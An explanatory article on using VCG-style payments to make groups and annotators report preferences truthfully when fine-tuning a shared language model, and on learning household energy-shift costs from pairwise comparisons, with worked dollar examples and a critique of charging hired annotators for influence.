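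Without payments, a group that sees some value in every answer can nearly always gain by understating the value of its least favourite answer. Suppose two hospitals of equal size share a model that can give a brief or a detailed answer. The first hospital values a model that always gives brief answers at $1,000 and one that always gives detailed answers at $400. The second has the opposite values. The starting model gives each kind of answer half the time, and it still does so after training if both hospitals report honestly. If the first hospital claims that detailed answers are worth nothing to it, the share of brief answers rises to 60%.

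Sun and colleagues remove the temptation with a version of the VCG payment. The provider calculates how well a model trained without the first hospital would serve everyone else, again subtracting the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The hospital pays the difference between this figure and the same figure for the actual model, so it pays for the harm its influence does to others.

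| First hospital's report | Brief answers | Value to it | Payment | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | $700 | $44 | $656 |
| Detailed answers are worth nothing | 60% | $759 | $123 | $636 |

The lie gains the hospital $59 in value but costs it another $79. Reporting both size and preferences honestly is a dominant strategy, and an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it.

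The guarantee weakens if the provider's measure of a group's preferences contains errors. If the measure is never wrong by more than ε for any answer, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences. For a hospital that counts as one member, errors of up to $50 would allow a gain of up to $100. Honesty beat lying by only $20 in the example, so this limit doesn't rule out a profitable lie.

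Calculating exact payments also takes a lot of computation, because the provider has to train an extra model for each group, leaving that group out. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping this extra training early or reusing versions saved during the main training. If the provider stops early, honesty is still each group's best strategy, but the provider may end up paying some groups. Reusing saved versions requires no extra training, but honesty is no longer strictly guaranteed to be the best strategy.

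The researchers tested the payments with Llama 2, an open language model, and two imaginary groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. A group could get a better model for itself by overstating its size or exaggerating its disagreement with the other group, but with the payments, honesty gave it the highest net benefit in every case. The experiment used a small set of blended models instead of full training.

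The earlier paper *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar charges for annotators who report probabilities. In its example, one annotator gives the first answer 60% and everyone else gives it 20%. The developer takes the lowest probability that anyone gave each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives the first answer 33%. The first annotator can raise that to 60% by claiming to be 87% sure. Park and colleagues acknowledge that most RLHF doesn't impose costs on annotators. They suggest that a government could impose them through taxes, or large AI companies through negative payments.

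### Would hired annotators pay?

Hospitals that share a model are customers, so billing them is normal, but annotators expect to be paid. A buyer could therefore pay annotators a fixed wage and deduct the charge from it. Sun and colleagues show that, for common training methods, two truthful payment rules can differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the participant's own report, and a fixed wage is such an amount. In the hospital example, a wage of $123 would ensure that the first participant never owed money.

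But the charge works only if it is on the same scale as the participant's interest in the model. Sun and colleagues put every member's preferences on a common scale, for example by treating everyone's favourite answer as equally valuable. That may be acceptable for similar hospitals, but one annotator may care intensely about how the model discusses religion while another never intends to use it. If the buyer let annotators state dollar values instead, richer people could afford more influence.

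The charge also falls on people whose honest views change the model. A buyer who recruits annotators with unusual opinions to make its data more representative would pay them less than annotators who agree with everyone else. A fixed wage would not solve this, because the charge deducted from it would still be larger for annotators whose views changed the model.

### Learning people's costs from their choices

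People may find it easier to compare two options than to put a price on either, so *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* describes a VCG auction that asks for comparisons instead of bids. Its example is a grid operator that pays households to shift their use of heating or cooling. Most people could say which of two changes they would mind less, though few could put a price on an hour in a cold room.

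The operator assumes that a household's cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as the square of the energy it shifts in each room, but doesn't know the weights. It chooses pairs of changes using D-optimal design, a statistical method that picks the questions whose answers will narrow down the weights most. With d features, it needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different pairs, which it can repeat. Five features would need at most 15 different pairs, however many changes were possible.

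The operator then estimates the weights that make the household's answers most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose shifting x units of energy costs a household $w·x², and the household prefers shifting one unit to shifting two in 73% of comparisons. According to the formula, a 73% preference means a cost difference of $1. Shifting two units costs $4w and shifting one costs $w, so 3w = 1 and w is about 0.33.

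Suppose the operator needs to shift three units and a second household has a weight of 0.17, half the first household's. The cheapest plan is for the first household to shift one unit and the second to shift two. The first household's VCG payment is what it would cost the second to shift all three units, $1.50, minus what it costs the second to shift two, $0.67. The first household therefore receives $0.83 for a change that costs it $0.33, a profit of $0.50.

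If the first household exaggerates its discomfort, it will choose the smaller shift more often. Suppose it does so 88% of the time, which doubles its estimated weight. The operator then asks it to shift only 0.6 units and pays it 54 cents. After its true cost of 12 cents, its profit falls to 42 cents because it missed out on shifting that would have paid more than it cost.

With K comparisons per household, the error in the estimates shrinks like K^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. The same error limits how much a household can gain by lying and how much an honest one can lose. The total cost exceeds the minimum by at most about this error times the number of households. Going from 100 comparisons per household to 10,000 would cut all these limits to roughly a tenth.

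When the operator buys energy shifts repeatedly, it alternates between learning and using what it has learned. In the learning rounds, it pays a fixed amount that covers any possible cost, as in the explore-then-commit auction. The phases that use VCG payments get longer as the estimates improve. If each learning phase has 60 rounds, the VCG phase that follows has 50 rounds in the first stage, 100 in the fourth and 500 in the hundredth.

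Over T rounds, the upper bounds on a household's gain from lying, an honest household's loss and the extra social cost all grow roughly as T^(2/3). The guarantees therefore hold only on average over the long run, as with Leon and Etesami's method.

In the simulations, one household answered as if its cost weights were higher or lower than they really were. The table shows its largest gain, in dollars, in any of 20 runs after 1,000 comparisons.

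| Change in claimed cost weights | Paid its own estimated cost | VCG payment |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

The true weights were between 0.1 and 0.5, so these lies were large, and VCG payments removed most of the reward for them. But the simulations covered only four simple lies and included no real households. Real people might not follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and their costs might change from day to day.

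The operator also has to know how consistently each household chooses. If a household often answers at random, the operator will underestimate how much it minds the larger shift. The paper suggests measuring consistency by offering the same change at two different payments and counting how often the household takes the higher one. But nearly everyone will take the extra money every time, so this could overstate how consistently people compare discomforts.

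### Judging someone else's chatbot

The method works because each household judges changes to its own home, and its answers help determine which change it has to live with. A household that exaggerates its discomfort loses profitable work, and one that understates its discomfort may have to give up more heating than the payment is worth.

A buyer of labels could use the same method to learn how burdensome annotators find the work. An annotator who can't put a price on comparing contracts might still know that she would rather do 60 comparisons of poems than 40 of contracts. Her answers would concern how she spends her own time, not which poem is better, and the buyer would use them to set her workload.

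Annotators judge answers that other people will read, so an annotator who doesn't care about the model loses nothing if her labels train it badly. If she is paid a flat rate, she has no reason to lie about which answer she prefers, but she also has no reason to work out which one that is.

Charging her for influence would make things worse. Suppose she takes the first hospital's place and receives the fixed wage of $123. After careful reading, she concludes that patients would value brief answers at $1,000 and detailed ones at $400. If she reports this, the provider deducts $44 because her report changes the model, and she keeps $79. If she instead reports that the two are equally good, her report doesn't change the model, and she keeps the full $123.

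As intended, the VCG payment has led the annotator to reveal truthfully that she has no stake in the outcome. But the buyer wanted her judgement of the answers, and she can report that they are equally good without reading either.
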